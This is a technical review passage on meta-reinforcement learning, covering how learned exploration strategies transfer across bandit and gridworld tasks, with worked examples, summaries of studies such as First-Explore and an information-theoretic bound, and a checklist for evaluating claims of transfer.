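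Some behavioural tests can still narrow the possibilities. Information has no use after the last pull of a task, so an agent that knows it is on the last pull and still gives up reward to test an uncertain arm isn't simply maximising reward. It may value information for its own sake, or it may be following a habit that ignores how many pulls are left. Changing the reward, the number of pulls or how much reward the agent must give up for information can rule out particular habits and objectives, but stored responses could also produce any finite set of choices.

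Telling whether the agent follows a fixed rule or searches for the option that scores best under some objective requires evidence from inside the network. Researchers would have to find activity that represents the options the agent is considering and the scores it gives them. Then, in tasks they had not used to find that activity, they could alter a score and see whether the agent's choice changes as it should under the supposed objective. Decoding a belief about the best arm is not enough, because a network can use such a belief in a fixed rule or in a search.

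## Training agents whose exploration transfers better

In the noise-free bandit with $\sigma_p=1$, an agent trained only on 10-pull tasks never tries the uncertain arm, however long a new task lasts. Adding longer tasks to the training distribution could help, but how much depends partly on what the agent can find out about its current task's length.

### Varying the training tasks

Suppose half the training tasks last 10 pulls and half last 100. Four strategies have these expected rewards:

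| Strategy | 10 pulls | 100 pulls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explore at once | −0.25 | 7.25 | 3.50 |
| Wait until pull 11, then explore | 0 | 6.42 | 3.21 |
| Explore at once, but only in long tasks | 0 | 7.25 | 3.62 |

An agent that doesn't know the task's length does best to explore immediately, which gives an average of 3.50. Telling it the length lets it skip the test in short tasks, but this raises the average only to 3.62, so the mixture prevents most of the loss by itself.

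The agent could also discover a task's length by counting pulls, because only long tasks reach pull 11. But by waiting until then, it loses ten pulls on which it could have used what it learned, so waiting is worthwhile only if fewer than 23% of tasks are long.

Knowing the task length matters more when rewards are noisy. For example, with $\sigma_l=1.6$, task lengths of 10 and 200, and plans that fix the number of exploratory pulls, immediately exploring for five pulls loses 0.7 on average, because it does more harm in short tasks than good in long ones. Waiting until pull 11 before exploring for five pulls earns 1.5, and an agent that knows the length earns 1.7.

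However, the waiting strategy suits only these two lengths. In a 20-pull task, the agent would start exploring with ten pulls left and lose 4.8. Telling the agent the task's length doesn't fully solve this problem. In the noise-free bandit, an agent trained on 10 and 100 pulls could learn the best rule, which is to explore in every task of at least 14 pulls, or it could learn to explore only in tasks of at least 60. Both rules earn the same in training, but the second earns 3.1 less in a 50-pull task. Training on many lengths leaves less room for such mistakes than training on two extremes.

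Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether it helps to know how long a task will last. They studied learned update rules, which adjust the weights of a separate network as it learns a task rather than relying on memory alone. One version of the rule received the total number of steps and the fraction already used. On grid worlds outside its training set, it reached a higher final reward than the ordinary version at every length tested. It also kept the network's choices random for longer when more steps were available. The ordinary version followed the same schedule at all lengths, so exploring enough for long tasks meant doing worse in short ones.

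Even with the length as an input, the rule didn't adapt to it when Jackson and colleagues trained the rule with gradients that covered only a short window of updates. It did adapt when they used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the rule and favour those that give a higher reward at the end of the whole task. A designer who adds a length input must therefore also check that the outer loop covers the whole task.

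Varying a feature during training works because agents that ignore it then lose reward. Suppose the pointer in the eleven-armed task indicates a wrong arm in one training task out of ten. An agent that tries other arms when the indicated arm gives a low reward averages 19.22, while one that keeps pulling the indicated arm averages 18.95. The difference is small, but without misleading pointers it would be zero, and the agent would have no reason to learn to check the pointer. This training would still not prepare the agent for tasks where a different arm is the pointer.

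In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry and combine objects in a grid world to make a goal object. They varied one feature of the tasks at a time: the layout of the walls, the objects involved or the shape of the recipe. They trained an agent on one set of tasks, then switched it to a new set while continuing to update its weights. The more varied the first set was, the less the agent's success dropped at the switch. In a second domain, the initial drop shrank from about 0.95 to 0.5 as the number of object assignments in the first set rose from 1 to 1,000.

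The new tasks always varied the same feature as the training tasks, and the rules for combining objects never changed. The results therefore don't show that training on varied layouts prepares an agent for new rules. The agent could also see the whole grid, so success depended less on searching than in a bandit.

When training tasks are more varied, the agent has to spend part of each task finding out which kind of task it is in, and its memory has to hold enough evidence to do so. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) reports that models learning how an environment responds to actions needed both varied environments and a long enough context, though it didn't study how an agent should choose its actions. Training can also become less reliable, as it did when Mehta and colleagues widened the range of goals.

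### Training exploring and exploiting separately

Even a well-chosen set of tasks doesn't help if the outer loop trains the agent not to explore. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, Norman and Clune (2023) explain that this can happen when exploring lowers reward at first. The outer loop then discourages exploration before the agent has learned to use what it finds, and the agent can't learn this without exploring.

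The noise-free bandit with 100 pulls and $\sigma_p=1$ shows how reliable the agent has to be. Suppose it tries the uncertain arm once and afterwards picks the better arm on a fraction $q$ of its pulls, with its mistakes falling at random. Exploring is then worth

$$-1+99\left[0.0833\,q-1.0833\,(1-q)\right],$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above about 94%. An untrained network picks at random, so the easiest way for it to earn more is to take the safe arm more often. This is one route to the non-exploring strategy that some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks learned.

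First-Explore avoids the problem by training two policies, which share a transformer but have separate final layers:

1. The explore policy plays an episode, which the program adds to the history.
2. The exploit policy reads the history and plays one episode, trying to earn as much as it can. The program does not add this episode to the history.
3. If the exploit episode earns more than any earlier one in the same task, the explore policy learns to repeat the kind of exploration that preceded it. If the episode at least equals the previous best, the exploit policy learns to repeat its own choices.
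4. After training, the researchers test different switching points on new tasks. They choose the number of exploratory episodes, $k$, that gives the highest total reward when the agent exploits for the rest of the task.

The explore policy's own reward plays no part in its training, so a costly search doesn't count against it.

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a method that adds a training bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They used three kinds of task:

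- *Bandits.* One of ten arms always pays 0.5. The other nine have noisy rewards, with means drawn from a normal distribution around 0. A task lasts 100 pulls.
- *Treasure rooms.* The agent searches a nine-by-nine grid containing eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2. A task has ten episodes of nine steps.
- *Ray mazes.* The agent navigates a generated maze by distance readings. Each of three visible goals gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise −1, and the agent can collect from only one goal per episode.

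In the treasure rooms, an unfamiliar object is worth −1 on average. One object in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so a first visit is worthwhile only if the agent will have more than three chances to return to a good object. For bandits and treasure rooms, the researchers also built versions in which exploring costs nothing at first:

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
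|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure rooms, values −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, values 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

(The researchers left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because they couldn't get either to perform well even on the easier version.)

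Four of the five RL² runs on the harder bandit pulled only the safe arm and earned a reward of exactly 50. Lowering that arm's reward from 0.5 to 0 more than doubled the average reward, even though it reduced the reward available in every task. This is good evidence that the runs failed because exploring lowers reward at first. In the ray maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place, while First-Explore came fairly close to the maximum possible average reward of 0.64.

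On the harder bandit, First-Explore also beat Thompson sampling, which earned 123.3, and UCB, which earned 116.8. The win over UCB is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the standard constant $c=1$, and a better constant can improve UCB a lot.

All these tests used new tasks from the training distribution, so they show that First-Explore can repair failed training, but not that its exploration transfers. The explore policy learns which actions were informative in the training tasks. In the eleven-armed task, it would presumably learn to pull the pointer first, and would still do so after the pointer had moved. Having separate policies makes a change in task length easier to handle, because a designer can choose a new $k$ without retraining. But choosing $k$ requires sample tasks of the new length, and both policies may have to handle longer histories than those in training.

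Norman and Clune point out other limits. The agent explores for a fixed number of episodes even if it finds a good option early. The explore policy learns to help only the next exploit episode, so it may not plan a search that takes several episodes. Penalties during exploration don't affect its training, so it also doesn't learn to avoid harming itself or others. Their example is a robot chef that damages a kitchen while trying out a recipe, and they suggest a separate penalty for unsafe actions.

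### Rewarding exploration directly

A designer can instead keep a single policy and give it a bonus for exploring. HyperX does this, but shrinks the bonus to zero over training. In the harder treasure rooms, its agents moved around while the bonus lasted, then learned to stay still as it disappeared. Training for ten times as long had the same result. Once the bonus is gone, the outer loop again optimizes only total reward, so the agent keeps exploring only if it has already learned to earn more reward by doing so.

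Yang and Chen build the bonus into the training of a decision-pretrained transformer. A second network predicts the mean reward $\mu_a$ of each arm from the history. If its prediction is $q_a$, and $a^*$ is the best arm, the transformer's training minimises

$$-\log\pi(a^*\mid H)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a\mid H)\,(q_a-\mu_a)^2.$$

The first part rewards the transformer for predicting the best arm. The second rewards it for choosing arms whose means the other network predicts badly, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this bonus. Suppose there are two arms and, given the history, arm 1 has a 90% chance of being the better one. Without the bonus, an ideal transformer chooses arm 2 with probability 0.10. If the other network predicts arm 1's mean exactly but is off by 0.1 for arm 2, a bonus with $\lambda=100$ raises that probability to 0.32.

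An ideal predictor would output each arm's expected mean given the history. Its average squared error would then equal the remaining uncertainty about the arm, so the bonus would work much like UCB's. But this uncertainty depends on the training distribution. With the training reward variance of 0.1, five pulls reduce the variance of an arm's estimated mean to about 0.016. If the reward variance rises to 0.9, five pulls reduce it only to about 0.057. A predictor fitted to the old noise level therefore underestimates the uncertainty, and a transformer trained alongside it has learned to explore too little for the new tasks.

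This may partly explain why the bonus helped less as the noise increased. It helped most when the transformers had trained on the biased, low-noise histories. Yang and Chen say that the method can't replace varied data or a proper estimate of uncertainty. They tested only three-armed bandits, so it is unclear whether the bonus would help when the length of a task or the links between arms change.

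The method also needs the true mean of each arm during training, but in preliminary tests, average rewards from the recorded episodes worked about as well. Training and running two networks of equal size takes roughly twice as much compute as using one. The bonus needs tuning because if $\lambda$ is too large, the transformer doesn't choose good arms often enough and training may not converge.

An agent rewarded for copying a good explorer can still become greedier than that explorer, as Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for matching UCB.

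### Letting the weights keep changing

The agents described so far keep their weights fixed after training. Continuing to update the weights lets an agent revise the assumptions it learned in the outer loop. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, these updates recovered much of the performance that agents with fixed weights had lost, but they required far more experience and worked poorly when the agents rarely found a reward.

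The designer also has to decide when the updates should begin. An agent could start updating when it gets rewards that would be unlikely in its training tasks. Suppose an arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 in training but now does so with probability 0.6. An agent comparing these two rates needs about 85 pulls on average to collect 100-to-1 evidence for the lower one. This threshold keeps the risk of a false alarm below 1%, but in a 100-pull task the alarm comes too late to be of much use. The agent needs even more pulls if the alternative rates aren't specified in advance.

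Such an alarm would miss an agent that always takes the safe arm, because that agent receives only zeros, as in training. Those zeros also provide no signal for updating its weights. The designer would need another trigger for the updates, such as the task running longer than those in training, and would also have to make the agent try the other arm.

Varied training can help an agent with one change of task but hinder it over many. Seth and colleagues trained their agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, with the weights changing throughout. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes in each set, success at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, the agent did better at first but reached only 0.81 on the tenth. However, this agent's success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on that set.

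The researchers conclude that the agent kept improving at what all the sets had in common but became worse at learning what was specific to a new set. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried each remedy separately, so a combination might still work. Most of these experiments used three training runs per setting. The results give designers a reason to test whether an agent keeps learning, because good performance just after a change doesn't guarantee that it will.

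Better memory may reduce the need for weight updates. Najar and colleagues' agent stores summaries of past episodes. They report that on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it beat the other methods by up to about 40% in success rate on kinds of task it had not trained on. However, success rates don't show how much of the gain came from better exploration.

### What theory can guarantee

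Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives limits on how far an agent's average reward can fall between $n$ training tasks and a new distribution of tasks. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) The analysis assumes that the training tasks are independent draws from one distribution, that states and actions are finite in number, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the expected fall is at most

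$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D}+\sqrt{\frac{2I_1}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2I_2}{n}}\right].$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the new distribution is from the training distribution. $I_1$ measures how strongly the trained weights depend on the particular tasks drawn. $I_2$ sums the information each adapted policy keeps about its own training task. Training on more tasks reduces the $I_1$ term but not $D$. The $I_2$ term can also remain, because $I_2$ grows with the number of tasks.

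The limit can be loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward can't exceed 100. Suppose all training tasks are of kind A, while the new tasks are 90% A and 10% B. Then $D=-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$, and the first part of the limit alone allows the reward to fall by 46. The true fall caused by the change in tasks can't exceed 10, since only a tenth of the new tasks are of kind B. If half the new tasks are of kind B, the first part rises to 118, which is more than the agent could lose.

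In the reverse case, where training includes both kinds of task but the agent later meets only kind A, $D$ is infinite even though the agent has trained on everything it will meet. Liu therefore derives a separate limit for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and then face a narrower one. This limit can get worse when a designer adds many training tasks unrelated to the new ones. The theory therefore gives no general guarantee that more variety helps, although a worse limit doesn't prove that the agent itself would do worse.

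Liu also splits $D$ into changes in starting states, in the effects of actions and in rewards, which can help a designer see which change matters most. But the last two add up over every step, so the guarantee quickly becomes useless as tasks get longer. For example, if an arm's payout falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.05 per pull, or 5 over 100 pulls, and the resulting limit is about three times the highest possible reward.

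Another of Liu's results covers agents that update their weights using gradients with added random noise. The noise can reduce the parts of the limit that come from $I_1$ and $I_2$, but $D$ remains, so the result doesn't guarantee that such an agent will recover from a large change.

A small fall in reward isn't evidence of good exploration, because the reward of an agent that never explores may not fall at all. Liu relates the fall to the distance from the best achievable performance, but this assumes that training found the weights with the highest reward on the training tasks. The agents that got stuck in Norman and Clune's experiments didn't meet that condition.

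### A checklist for claims of transfer

1. *Find the feature that changed.* It should be one that training held constant, or a value outside the training range. New tasks from the same generator test learning, not this kind of transfer.
2. *Check that the best exploration strategy changed too.* If the old strategy also suits the new tasks, success doesn't show that the agent adapted.
3. *Look for the right comparisons.* These are the reference policies for the old and new tasks, or good approximations, and a network of the same design that trained on the new tasks.
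4. *Look past the average reward.* Choices on probe tasks, suffix failures and the spread across tasks can reveal an agent that usually does well but sometimes abandons the best option.
5. *Count the seeds and episodes.* Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the 95% confidence level takes about 300 independent episodes without a failure.
6. *Ask what help the agent had.* Researchers may have used the new tasks to choose a switching point, tune a bonus, select a network or update its weights. The claim should include the cost of that help.
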